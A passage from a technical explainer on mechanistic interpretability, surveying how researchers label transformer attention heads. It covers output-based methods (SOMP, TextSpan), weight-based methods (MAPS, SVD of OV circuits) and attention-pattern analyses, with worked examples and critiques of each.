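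"Variance" can be measured about zero or about the average output, and the choice can change the result. In the example above, the two outputs have a total squared length of 17 + 17 = 34. A list containing only October explains 32 of this, or 94%, and a list containing only July explains the other 6%. If the average output, (4, 0), is subtracted first, October explains 0% and July explains 100%. The score favours heads that write the concept on every prompt when measured about zero, and heads whose output along the concept's directions changes with the prompt when measured about the average. SOMP starts from the raw outputs, so a constant push towards one word can take up the early rounds.

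The score also depends on the length of the word list. With enough rounds, adding words can only increase the variance explained, so a long list of countries has an advantage over the twelve months. Comparing two heads on the same list is reasonable, but raw scores don't show whether a head is more specialised in countries than in months.

Basile and colleagues warn that incomplete or noisy word lists can steer the search towards the wrong concept. This happened with Gemma3-12B, a model that handles images and text. Some words on their sentiment list were not single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, so the dictionary represented them by pieces. The researchers restricted the list to single-token words to keep SOMP from selecting heads that specialise in individual letters rather than sentiment. Ranking heads by score would not have revealed the problem, because the letter heads did explain the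 list well.

Even a clean list tests only the concept someone thought of. The vectors for countries, nationalities, languages and capitals are probably related, so a head that scores high for countries might score even higher for languages. Scoring each head on lists of similar length for several related concepts would make the label more convincing.

### Averaging over the prompt

Before applying SOMP, Basile and colleagues averaged each head's output over the tokens of the prompt. Most of the methods in the previous section use only the last position, where the model predicts the answer. At earlier positions, a head's output directly affects only the prediction of the next word of the question. The average therefore describes what the head writes across the whole question, which may differ from what it contributes to the answer.

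Averaging over positions also favours heads that write the same thing everywhere. Suppose a prompt has 25 tokens and a head adds 5 to the logit of "October" at the last position and nothing elsewhere. Its average is 0.2. Another head that adds 0.5 at every position has an average of 0.5, although it contributes only a tenth as much at the last position, where the answer appears.

The fixed wording around each question also affects the average. The TriviaQA template includes an instruction to answer in 1–3 words, so every prompt contains the digits 1 and 3, which are both on SOMP's list for the numbers head. The head may well promote numbers in general, but the analysis is worth repeating with a template that contains no digits.

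### Sentences instead of tokens

The approach comes from research on images. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) studied CLIP, a 2021 model that maps images and captions into one vector space, where matching images and captions have similar vectors. The version they analysed encodes images with a transformer. As in a language model, the final vector is a sum of the components' contributions, and they could express each contribution in the space shared with captions. The vector for a sentence can therefore be used to interpret a contribution, as an unembedding vector is in a language model.

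Gandelsman and colleagues prepared 3,498 image descriptions with ChatGPT and wrote an algorithm called TextSpan to select from them. For each description, TextSpan takes the dot product with the head's output on every image and computes the variance across images. It selects the description with the highest variance, removes that description's direction from the head's outputs and from the other descriptions, and repeats.

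*ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind *Head Pursuit*, proves that TextSpan is SOMP with two changes. TextSpan first projects the descriptions onto the main directions of the head's output, and it ranks them by the variance of their dot products instead of the sum of their absolute values. TextSpan therefore finds words for what changes from one input to the next, while SOMP also finds words for what stays the same. In the example above, October's dot products are 4 and 4, which have no variance, so TextSpan would choose July first instead of October.

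In a large CLIP model, ViT-L, Gandelsman and colleagues applied TextSpan to the 64 heads of the last four layers, which have most of the direct effect on the image vector. Some heads got strikingly uniform descriptions:

| Head | Label | Some of the top descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| L22H11 | colours | a charcoal gray colour, a sepia-toned photograph, an image with a red colour |
| L22H8 | letters | photos with the letters V, F and D |
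| L23H10 | counting | images with six subjects or four people, the number fifteen |
| L21H11 | geolocation | photos from the Arizona desert, Cyprus and Seoul |

One experiment tested whether the descriptions captured what the heads do. It replaced each head's output with its projection onto 60 descriptions, and everything else in the image vector with averages. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, fell only from 75.25% to 72.77%. This small drop is weak evidence for the descriptions, because a head in ViT-L writes to a space of about 64 dimensions, and almost any 60 independent directions within that space would preserve most of its output. Stronger evidence is that the ChatGPT descriptions gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every size tested, from 10 directions to 60.

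However, after seeing the first results, the researchers added to the pool of descriptions by asking ChatGPT for more examples of patterns they had found, such as more descriptions of colours. A head that responds to colour then has more colour descriptions to match, so its list looks purer than it would have with the original pool. A language model's vocabulary avoids this problem because it is fixed in advance, but it contains only single tokens.

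Many heads had no clear role. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that these heads may not represent a coherent property, that the pool may lack the right descriptions, or that several heads may have a meaning only in combination. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) compares TextSpan's descriptions for a head with those that best match its first principal component, the direction along which its output varies most. For one head in layer 22 of OpenCLIP-L, the two sets were almost the same, so one direction was enough to recover the label. For a head in layer 20, they shared only a broad theme. Five words are likely to describe the first kind of head much better than the second.

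### How labels change with the dataset

A decomposition can only find directions along which the inputs make the head's output large or variable, so its results depend on the inputs. Maiorca tested how much by comparing the principal components of each OpenCLIP-L head on ImageNet with those on 13 other image datasets. Heads in the early layers had nearly the same components on every dataset. The similarity fell with depth, and in the last layers a few heads stood out for each dataset.

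The counting head L23H10 was highly active on two datasets of digits, as expected from its label. L23H1 was too, but it was also active on images of random pixels, which rules it out as a digit specialist. Controls with meaningless inputs are easy to run, and a similar check with random tokens would be useful for heads like those in Mistral-7B.

Basile and colleagues found related patterns in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a language model that receives images through a separate vision encoder. They averaged each head's output over the image patches and scored it against the class names of several classification datasets. The 16 highest-scoring heads for MNIST (handwritten digits) overlapped considerably with those for SVHN (house numbers). Both datasets have digits as class names, which could account for some of the overlap. Two datasets of satellite and aerial images, EuroSAT and RESISC45, also shared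 many heads.

### Later work on vision-language models

Text-based labelling has since become a common way to sort heads in image models. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) ran TextSpan on six CLIP models and had ChatGPT name the property that each head's descriptions share. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DeAR*, used TextSpan's phrases to separate heads with one main topic from those with many, then controlled which heads new training could affect. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) cites later research that also found the letter-reading heads, in late layers.

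Some researchers combine the words with other evidence. *Counting Circuits* (2026) labels heads in large vision-language models by their top ten vocabulary projections, their attention and their importance to the task. One group of heads decodes to the correct count while attending relatively little to the image. Another group gives more than half its attention to the image but does not decode to numbers, so a method based only on words would miss it.

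*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), by contrast, describes 12 heads in a vision transformer as minimally specialised. Activity and causal contributions were spread only slightly more unevenly over these heads than over random groupings of the same dimensions. This measure depends on whether a few heads dominate on a given image, so the result does not directly contradict the labels for CLIP. Twelve heads could each write about a different property and still be equally active on every image. But the result does count against the assumption that a head is the natural unit to label, because the active dimensions were spread across heads.

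## Reading a head's category from its weights

A label based on a head's outputs depends partly on which prompts the researcher runs, but the head's weights are the same for every prompt. Several methods therefore use the weights alone to calculate what the head would output for each token in the vocabulary.

### A table of every token against every other

The calculation multiplies the embedding matrix E, the head's OV circuit and the unembedding:

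M = E · W_V W_O · W_U

M has a row and a column for every token. Its entry M(s,t) is the amount the head would add to the logit of token t if it attended only to token s, ignoring layer normalisation and anything earlier layers had added to s. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls the matrix product M the full OV circuit.

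The row for "France" gives the head's effect on every logit when it attends to "France". The column for "Paris" shows which source tokens make the head promote "Paris". The invented sports heads B and C are easy to tell apart in M. Head B promotes all sports whatever it attends to, so its rows are nearly the same and its column for "tennis" is high in every row. Head C's column for "tennis" is high only in the rows for tennis players.

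In GPT-2, the table for a single head has about 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to read, and GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads. MAPS, a method Elhelo and Geva published in December 2024, offers two ways to choose what to look at. One starts from a list of known word pairs, and the other starts from the tokens on which the head acts most strongly.

The raw embedding of "France" is also a poor substitute for the vector that a head halfway up the network receives. Elhelo and Geva therefore pass the embeddings through the model's first MLP before multiplying, except for heads in the first layer, which run before that MLP. They also skip this step for Llama-3.1 70B, because the results were better without it.

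### Scoring a head against known pairs

To test whether a head maps countries to capitals, MAPS takes a list of pairs such as (France, Paris) and checks each country's row:

relation score = number of pairs whose target is among the top k tokens in the source's row / number of pairs

For most relations, k is 10 in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-2. It is 25 in Llama-3.1, whose larger vocabulary has more tokens for the same word. Here is an invented head with four pairs:

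| Source | Target | Target's rank in the source's row | In the top 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | 1 | yes |
| Egypt | Cairo | 7 | yes |
| Japan | Tokyo | 24 | no |
| Chile | Santiago | 310 | no |

The score is 2/4, or 50%. With k = 25, Tokyo would also count, raising the score to 75%. Repeating the calculation with the row's signs reversed shows whether the head suppresses capitals.

Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. To check that this threshold is not too low, they replaced the heads' OV matrices with random ones that had the same average and spread. No random matrix reached 15% on any relation in five of the six models. In the sixth, GPT-2 XL, five random matrices did, compared with 250 of the trained heads.

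The random matrices don't rule out that a head passes by promoting the same ten capitals for every country. GPT-2's list has 43 country-capital pairs, so such a head would score 10/43, or 23%, without matching any country to its capital. In Llama-3.1, with 45 pairs and k = 25, a fixed list of capitals could score up to 56%. The best head in Llama-3.1 8B scores 49%, so the score alone can't show that this head treats countries differently. The best head in Pythia-12B scores 97%, far above the 31% that a fixed list could reach with that model's 32 pairs. It would help to report how often "Paris" reaches the top k for countries other than France.

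The test for name copying, where a head promotes the name it attends to, is stricter. It sets k to 1, or 3 in Llama-3.1, so a head that promotes a fixed list of names would score almost nothing. Earlier research on the "Mary and John" task had found three heads in GPT-2 Small that copy names and two that suppress them. MAPS found all five, along with 21 other name-copying heads, six of which the earlier research had classed as backups. Removing high-scoring heads usually made the model worse at the matching task.

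### Starting from the tokens a head changes most

A list of pairs can only test a relation that someone has thought of. To find a head's main operations without one, Elhelo and Geva measure how much the OV matrix stretches or shrinks each token's embedding vector e_t:

saliency of t = |e_t W_V W_O| / |e_t|

If "month" has length 2 before the multiplication and 3 after it, its saliency is 1.5. If "the" goes from length 5 to length 4, its saliency is 0.8, even though the head writes a longer vector for "the". MAPS takes the 30 tokens with the highest saliency and lists the five highest entries in each token's row.

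Elhelo and Geva give two reasons not to simply list the largest entries in M. Tokens with long embedding vectors produce large entries whatever the head does, and many of the largest entries may come from a few rows, or even one, which would describe the head's behaviour on only a few tokens. In GPT-2 XL the two approaches select almost entirely different pairs. Their average Jaccard similarity (the number of shared pairs divided by the number of distinct pairs across both sets) is 0.01, at which two sets of 150 pairs would share about three.

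So the choice makes a big difference, although the lack of overlap doesn't show which set describes the head better. One argument for saliency is that layer normalisation brings vectors to roughly the same length before a head reads them, so the original length of an embedding shouldn't matter. But saliency corrects only for the length of the source token's embedding, so target tokens with long unembedding vectors still have an advantage within each row.

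The table shows some of the pairs that MAPS returned for four heads.

| Model and head | Salient tokens and one token each promotes |
|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, L16H11 | weeks → months, month → year, years → decade |
| Pythia-6.9B, L15H3 | Roosevelt → 1943, Napoleon → 1800, Edison → 1920 |
| Pythia-6.9B, L22H13 | periodontal → dental, retinal → eye, ACL → knee |
| GPT-2 XL, L26H2 | Jedi → lightsaber, Klingon → starship, galaxy → Galactic |

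From the words it promotes alone, L15H3 would probably look like a "years" head. The pairs show that the years fit the person, which makes it closer to head C than to head B. L22H13 looks like an anatomy head, but it also maps "scalp" to "brain", so the relation may be a loose medical association rather than "condition to body part".

Elhelo and Geva also counted how many different tokens rank first in at least one row of M. In both Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL, this number generally fell with depth, apart from a slight rise in the last layers. They suggest that deeper heads map many inputs to a small set of outputs. A head that promotes one category would do this, but so would a head that promotes a few unrelated tokens.

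### Checking the scores against a running model

M describes what a head would write under idealised conditions. To test whether heads behave this way in practice, Elhelo and Geva put each source word into four short prompts, such as "This is a document about England". They projected every head's output at that word onto the vocabulary and checked whether the target ("London") was among the top k tokens. This gave each head a second relation score, based on its actual output. They then correlated these scores with the weight-based scores across all the heads in the model.

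They did this twice, once with normal attention and once with each head allowed to attend only to the source word. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1 8B:

| Relation | Correlation, source word only | Correlation, normal attention | Highest score from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Word to antonym | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
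| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Work to location | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

"Work to location" means pairs such as farmer and farm. The correlation for this relation may be low because no head in the model scores above 10% on it, so there is little real variation between heads to correlate. In Pythia-12B, one head scores 29%, and the correlation with attention restricted to the source word is 0.75.

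For the word-to-last-letter relation, however, the correlation is moderate when the head attends only to the word and drops by almost half with normal attention. Elhelo and Geva take this as a sign that some heads switch operations depending on the context. In the older models, the correlation drops even for relations with high scores. For name copying, it falls from 0.94 to 0.62 in Pythia-6.9B and from 0.97 to 0.70 in GPT-2 XL.

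The correlations are good evidence that M predicts what many heads write when they attend to a word. They are weaker evidence about how heads behave when the model answers a question, because the experiment reads the output at the source word. To answer "The capital of England is", a head has to attend back to "England" from a later position. A high correlation across a whole model can also depend heavily on a few high-scoring heads if most others score near zero on both measures.

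The lists contain only single-token words, but the results seem to extend to names made of several tokens. Elhelo and Geva repeated the test with multi-token source words in GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation was higher than the single-token correlation or within 0.05 of it.

### Antonym heads

Antonyms are a useful test of how specific a head is, because a word and its opposite usually belong to the same category. After "hot", an antonym head should promote "cold" in particular, while a head that promotes temperature words would also promote "hot" and "warm".

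One way to look for heads that promote a word's opposite is to take 54 pairs of opposites and keep only the rows and columns of M for those 108 words. In Pythia-1b, L9H1 ranks the correct opposite first in just over 60% of the rows. Some of its errors are reasonable, such as giving "soft" for "loud" where the listed opposite is "quiet". Eleven of 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters appear to have heads like this.

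Another head in Pythia-1b promotes both the word and its opposite. Its row for "north" has high entries for all four compass directions. This is a source-dependent category head, which identifies the source word's category and promotes the whole set. L15H3 in Pythia-2.8b instead promotes the opposite and suppresses the original word.

This test is easier in one respect than MAPS, because the opposite has to rank above only 107 other words, rather than in the top 10 or 25 of the whole vocabulary. Even with the MAPS requirement, Elhelo and Geva found 15 heads in Pythia-12B that pass the 15% threshold for antonyms, the best scoring 60%, and five in Llama-3.1 8B.

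The weights also suggest how antonym heads might work. Suppose the vector for "hot" is a + d and the vector for "cold" is a − d, where a stands for temperature and d for what distinguishes the two words. A head that keeps a and reverses d turns "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot". A direction that a matrix reverses is an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue, and the largest eigenvalues of the antonym heads' OV matrices are mostly negative. However, an attempt to isolate and manipulate these directions gave no clear result, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

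### Splitting a head into separate directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) can divide an OV matrix into parts and label each one without a list of word pairs. Researchers began reading OV matrices this way in 2022, starting with GPT-2. SVD rewrites the matrix so that, for any input vector x,

x W_V W_O = Σ_i σ_i (x · u_i) v_i

Each term reads along one direction, u_i, and writes along another, v_i. The singular value σ_i is the term's strength, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. The reading directions are at right angles to each other, as are the writing directions. A head with 64-dimensional value vectors has at most 64 terms.

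Researchers label a term by multiplying v_i by the unembedding and reading the top tokens. They can also compare u_i with the embeddings to see which tokens activate the term. If σ_i is 3 and x · u_i is 0.5, the term adds 1.5 v_i to the residual stream. If x · u_i is −0.5, it adds −1.5 v_i and promotes the tokens at the opposite end of the list, so each term can have two labels. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, one direction in L22H3 has words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other.

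Some heads in GPT-2 Medium have a theme that runs through most of their directions. L22H8 covers countries, cities and other places, although one of its directions is about computer operating systems. L22H3 has no overall theme, because its directions separately cover cold, rain, killing and dogs. A single label would fit L22H8 fairly well but L22H3 badly. A head's strongest direction often contains only very common words, so a label based on it alone would be uninformative for many heads.

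*Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) examined both the input and the output directions of heads in the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). In the last layer, nine of the 12 heads had a recognisable theme. The themes included gender words, places, personal names, and jobs and industries. The jobs head links "Dairy" to "USDA" (the US Department of Agriculture) and "trading" to "Sales". Four other heads dealt with punctuation, letters and numbers, or parts of words. In the middle layer that Molina examined, only one head was readable, and it combined politics with chemistry.

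### Domain-specific heads in Llama 2

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, used SVD to check labels they had obtained in another way. They ran Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences from each of several domains, including general web text, computer code, arithmetic and four languages. For each head, they measured how close its contribution came to the total vector it helped to form, then averaged this over the domain. Some heads that were unimportant on general text became important for code or for text in languages other than English. They then applied SVD to some of these heads, with these results:

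| Head | Important for | Some tokens from selected directions |
|---|---|---|
| L19H17 | code | return, returned; function, junit |
| L17H25 | code | userId, filename; iOS, Xcode, iPhone; java, JVM |
| L23H6 | non-English text | Russian, Chinese and Japanese characters; immagini, tout, pour |
| L13H17 | non-English text | Indones, Malays, £; Queensland, Sydney, Australian |

Ferrando and Voita conclude that what a head writes is consistent with when it is active. This is convincing for the two code heads and for L23H6. SVD can add detail to a broad label. For example, it separates variable names, Apple products and Java within L17H25, a "code" head.

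L13H17 is a weaker case. "Queensland", "Sydney" and "Australian" are ordinary English words, and the directions shown seem to represent foreign places more than foreign languages. Ferrando and Voita do note the cities, countries and currencies. The head may respond to non-English text and write geographic information. If so, "non-English head" is a better description of when the head matters than of what it promotes.

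### How far to trust singular vectors

If two singular values are equal, SVD does not give a unique pair of directions for them. Suppose a head writes sports words along v₁ and months along v₂ with equal strength. The directions (v₁ + v₂)/√2 and (v₁ − v₂)/√2 are then just as valid, provided the reading directions change to match. The first gives a list that mixes sports with months, while the second has sports at one end and months at the other. The head is the same, but its directions are now harder to label. When the values are only close, a small numerical error can mix the directions in much the same way. According to the documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, a software tool for this analysis, the vectors can differ from one device to another.

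SVD also requires its directions to be perpendicular, which may not match how the model organises meaning. The directions for "tennis" and "football" are probably not perpendicular, so SVD can't give each its own term. It tends to find one direction for what they share and another for how they differ.

Keeping only the first few terms of the SVD can leave out something important. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) compares transformer weight matrices with random ones and finds clear differences among the smallest singular values as well as the largest, which suggests that training shaped the weak directions too. *Beyond Components* (2025) treats a head's singular directions as separate units that can perform independent computations, and tests this on tasks such as the "Mary and John" task. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* uses SVD more narrowly, to see which tokens individual fact-supporting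 heads encode in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B.

Two papers from 2026 extend the approach beyond heads in language models. *From Weights to Concepts* applies it to CLIP, where one head's directions stand for different materials, including steel, paper and glass. In many of the heads it examines, the top reading and writing directions have closely related meanings. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* decomposes MLP layers and presents SVD as an alternative to methods that require training an extra network.

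### What the weights leave out

M and the singular-vector lists can describe only operations that single tokens can express. Elhelo and Geva expect MAPS to miss idioms and features that depend on a word's position. Each row of M starts from a token's embedding, without the information that most earlier layers would add. For example, the row for "Jordan" starts from a vector that could equally mean the country, so it may not show what a sports head would write for Michael Jordan.

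Elhelo and Geva found few heads in early layers that implement any of the relations they tested. They suggest that these layers compute general features that later layers use but that can't be expressed in the output vocabulary. The scarcity of such heads may depend on the method. Molina found no readable singular vectors in GPT-2's first layer, but when Molina applied the OV matrices of that layer's heads directly to the embedding of "time", most produced "time" or "Time".

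M also omits the bias, a constant vector that some models add when computing value vectors. Because attention weights add up to 1, the bias contributes the same amount to a head's output whatever the head attends to. A head could therefore promote sports words everywhere through its bias, and M would not show it. Elhelo and Geva included the value bias when they measured the heads' actual outputs, so the high correlations suggest that it seldom changes the result for their relations. Llama models don't have this problem because they have no value biases.

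The OV matrix contains no information about when a head attends to a token. L8H11 in GPT-2 Small scores 88% on name copying when measured from its weights. Its actual output scores only 23% on the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, but 92% when the prompt gives examples of names being repeated. Elhelo and Geva point out that the attention a head gives to the name can change with the context, and suggest extending MAPS to the QK circuit.

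## What a head attends to

A head's weights may show that it turns athletes' names into sports, but the strength of this effect in a given text depends on how much attention the name gets. Researchers labelled heads by what they attend to before they labelled them by what they promote. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied models that translate English into Russian, German and French. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. They called a head syntactic if it picked out a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than a guess based on the usual distance between the two words. In one model, the best head found a verb's object 78% of the time, while the guess was right 41% of the time. A third kind of head, always in the first layer, attended to the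 rarest words in the sentence.

None of these labels describes what the head writes. The rare-word head was also an early sign that attention weights are a poor guide to a head's importance. It contributed far more to the translation than any other head in its layer, although it rarely put much of its attention on any single token.

### Why raw attention weights mislead

A head's attention weights add up to 1, so it always attends to something. When a text contains nothing relevant to the head, most of its attention tends to go to the first token, which every later position can attend to. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A sports head might give nearly all its attention to the first token on most prompts, and its average weights would misleadingly suggest that it specialises in first tokens.

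The weights also leave out the size of the vector that the head takes from each position. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, correct for this by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector, v_s = x_s W_V, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1:

weighted attention(t,s) = A(t,s) · |v_s| / Σ_r A(t,r) · |v_r|

Here is an invented example:

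| Source token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Product | Weighted attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first token | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 30% |
| Federer | 0.08 | 2.5 | 0.20 | 67% |
| the | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 3% |

Federer seems to get almost no attention in the raw weights, yet he gets two thirds of the weighted attention. This correction is still incomplete because it uses the vector's length before W_O, which may shrink some directions more than others. A long vector may also point in a direction that has no effect on the words of interest.

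### A head that attends within categories

In GPT-2 Small, head L1H5 attends from a word to earlier words in the same category, such as from "cat" to "dog" and "horse", from "red" to "blue" and "green", or from "Monday" to "Tuesday". It does not attend from a word to itself or to earlier copies of that word. If the text so far contains no other word in the category, the head attends to the start-of-text marker, which acts as an attention sink.

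Researchers measured this behaviour on prompts of shuffled words from hand-picked categories, such as "blue sad cat purple purple 24 blue cat". For each prompt they made a mask M, a table with a 1 wherever the head should attend and a 0 everywhere else. In the row for "purple", "blue" gets a 1, while "cat" and "purple" get 0. The share of attention that falls inside the mask at position q, and the loss over n positions, are

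P(q) = Σ_k M(q,k) · A(q,k)

loss = −(1/n) Σ_q ln P(q)

A position with all its attention inside the mask adds nothing to the sum, while one with 80% inside adds 0.22 and one with 10% inside adds 2.30. The mask excludes the word itself, so a head has a low loss only if it attends to different words in the same category rather than to repeats of the same word. L1H5 had a uniquely low loss among the model's heads.

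The researchers then replaced the output of each earlier component with its average. Removing the position information or the first attention layer had almost no effect on L1H5, but the token embeddings and the first MLP both mattered. The head's attention therefore depends almost entirely on which tokens are present, and the weights are enough to calculate a score for every pair of tokens:

S = E′ W_Q W_Kᵀ E′ᵀ, where E′ = E + MLP(E)

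The matrix S describes the head's attention, as the matrix M of the previous section describes its output. The ten highest entries in the row for "red" are all forms of other colours, including green, blue, yellow and white. Clustering about 3,000 common English tokens by their scores also gave coherent groups, so the pattern extends well beyond the hand-picked words.

It is less obvious how a head can favour similar words while avoiding identical ones. The researchers split W_Q W_Kᵀ into a symmetric part and a remainder that always contributes zero to a token's score with itself. The symmetric part alone reproduced the behaviour. One can write it as a set of perpendicular directions p_i, each with an eigenvalue λ_i, so that

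score(x,y) = Σ_i λ_i (x · p_i)(y · p_i)

Suppose the first direction represents colour and has eigenvalue 1, while the second separates one colour from another and has eigenvalue −1. Let "red" be (2, 1), "blue" (2, −1) and "dog" (0, 1). The score of "red" with itself is 4 − 1 = 3, its score with "blue" is 4 + 1 = 5, and its score with "dog" is −1. "Red" therefore attends most to "blue" and least to "dog". The suggested mechanism for antonym heads is similar, except that the negative eigenvalues are in the OV circuit.

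The researchers reported that 33 of the 64 eigenvalues were negative. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because about half would be negative in a random matrix. A better test was to set the negative eigenvalues to zero or reverse their sign. When the researchers did this, tokens' scores with themselves rose and the semantic groups remained. In the example above, setting the second eigenvalue to zero gives "red" a score of 4 with both itself and "blue".

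This is good evidence about how the weights produce the scores. However, the rescaling experiment recalculated S instead of running the altered model on text, and the loss was measured on shuffled word lists, so neither shows how often L1H5 groups words this way in ordinary prose. The study also doesn't examine the head's output, which may matter mainly through its effect on the ten later layers.

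The words L1H5 attends to depend on the current word, so it has no fixed category. Calling it a "colours head" or an "animals head" would be wrong even as a description of what it attends to. An earlier survey of GPT-2 Small's heads associated it with succession and pairs, which fits "Monday" and "Tuesday" but is too narrow to cover "cat" and "horse".

### How attention narrows what a head extracts

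A head can also attend to a narrower category than its OV circuit suggests. Chughtai and colleagues found that L22H17 in Pythia-2.8b attends very strongly to Michael Jordan, whether the prompt asks about his sport, country or language, but less to athletes who play other sports.

This may explain why the head's OV circuit produced tennis words for Roger Federer, although Chughtai and colleagues describe the head as extracting only basketball. That test gave Federer's name all the head's attention. In an ordinary prompt his name would get less, so the head would promote tennis words less strongly. A label based on the OV circuit alone would therefore be too broad for this head.

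L17H2 attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or city. The subject's key is the same whatever the question, so the difference must come from the query at the final position. L22H17's attention to the subject varies mostly because of the subject's key. The attention of some other subject heads also varied between prompts, but mostly in ways the researchers could not interpret.

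### Concept induction heads

The attended token may also reveal little about what a head copies. An ordinary induction head attends to the token it is about to copy. Feucht and colleagues describe a second type, the concept induction head, which attends to the end of a word made of several tokens. If a model is about to repeat "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", an ordinary induction head attends to "window" and a concept induction head to "ane". By the middle layers, the vector at "ane" can represent the whole word, so someone who looked only at the attended tokens might wrongly conclude that the concept induction head specialises in word fragments.

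To find these heads, Feucht and colleagues wrote prompts in which a string of random tokens came before a name of several tokens, and then repeated the random string. They recorded each head's output at the end of the repeated string and inserted it into a prompt whose first half was different. They then added the name's first token and measured how much the insertion raised the probability of its second:

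concept score = average of [P(second token, with insertion) − P(second token, without)]

A head that helps with the second token of a name before the first has appeared is probably carrying information about the whole name. The head could instead be copying several tokens at a time, whatever they mean, but the largest effects were at most a third as big when random tokens replaced the names, which counts against this explanation.

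Across the heads of Llama-2-7b, the concept score had a correlation of 0.44 with value-weighted attention to the name's last token. For ordinary induction heads, the correlation between copying and attention to the next token was 0.63. Both correlations are highly significant, but the first means that attention accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in the concept score. Some heads also show both behaviours. L11H2 ranks third for copying single tokens, yet it gives considerable attention to the ends of words.

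In Llama-2-7b, the two types of head mattered for different tasks. Replacing the concept heads' outputs with averages reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left verbatim copying intact. Doing the same to the ordinary induction heads stopped the model from copying nonsense, but it could still translate. With 32 induction heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it should have copied, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the effect of disabling ordinary induction heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

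Concept heads therefore process meaning but are not specialised for a subject area. They can copy the meaning of a sports word or a month equally well, and the category of what they copy depends on the text.

### Explaining attention by pairs of features

An attention score depends on two vectors, so a list of attended tokens describes only half of it. Several recent methods split both vectors into features, which are directions that a sparse autoencoder or a similar network has learned and that ideally each stand for one concept. If feature i has strength a_i at the current position and feature j has strength b_j at the source, the score before scaling is approximately

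score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j · (f_i W_Q W_Kᵀ f_jᵀ)

where f_i and f_j are the features' directions. Suppose the current position has a "question about sport" feature with strength 2, and the source has "athlete" with strength 3 and "French" with strength 1. If the pair weights are 0.5 for athlete and −0.1 for French, the score is 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8. A label such as "attends to athletes when the question is about sport" would then describe the head better than "attends to athletes".

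*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns in this way and adds the results to attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the model's answer. According to *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), earlier work on circuits of features treated attention as a constant. Such circuits can show what a head moved but not why it attended to that position.

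Some of the feature pairs lower attention. In one experiment with multiple-choice questions, a model answered every question correctly until the researchers added signs of harmful intent, which cut its accuracy to 48.1%. Harm features at the source position and refusal features at the current position together reduced attention to the correct answer. A list of the most attended tokens would not show an effect like this.

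Researchers can also calculate the pair weights without running the model. One set of tables lists the strongest pairs for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, from a dictionary of about 16,000 features. In head 7, many of the highest positive weights pair a feature with itself, including legal terms (0.32) and restaurant reviews (0.25). The weight is negative (−0.33) for legal terms at the source and structured data at the current position. This head thus seems to attend within topics, somewhat as L1H5 does.

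Head 0 in the same layer appears to attend mostly to the previous token, but its OV table relates content features. For example, a feature for mathematical constants at the source suppresses a feature for social equity in the output. This may mean the head helps determine which sense of "equal" applies. "Previous-token head" and "mathematics head" could both be reasonable labels, since the first describes where the head attends and the second describes part of what it writes.

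These tables are only suggestive. The calculation leaves out the model's position encoding, and many of the feature descriptions, which GPT-4o wrote, are poor. The weights also don't show how often two features occur together, and a pair with a large weight has no effect if its features never appear in the same text.

The number of pairs is also a problem, since 16,000 features give more than 250 million pairs per head. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* learns separate features for queries and keys, then masks out the pairs that make little difference to attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a few small subspaces in which queries and keys align to produce high attention scores. Such a subspace could represent a whole category without a separate entry for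 each pair of features.

### Choosing heads by what they write towards the answer

Measuring attention and measuring output can also identify different heads as important. One established method for finding "retrieval heads", which fetch information from a long text, is to hide a sentence in unrelated text and ask the model about it. A head gets credit when its most attended token is in the hidden sentence and is the same token that the model produces. This works when the model copies the answer word for word, but works badly when the model has to interpret the sentence. The best head's score fell from 0.97 on a literal task to 0.03 on NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions require such interpretation.

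Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, propose a score called LOCOS that includes the OV circuit. It starts from direct logit attribution, split by source position. If u_y is the unembedding vector of the correct answer token, the contribution from position s is

φ(s) = A(t,s) · (x_s W_V W_O) · u_y

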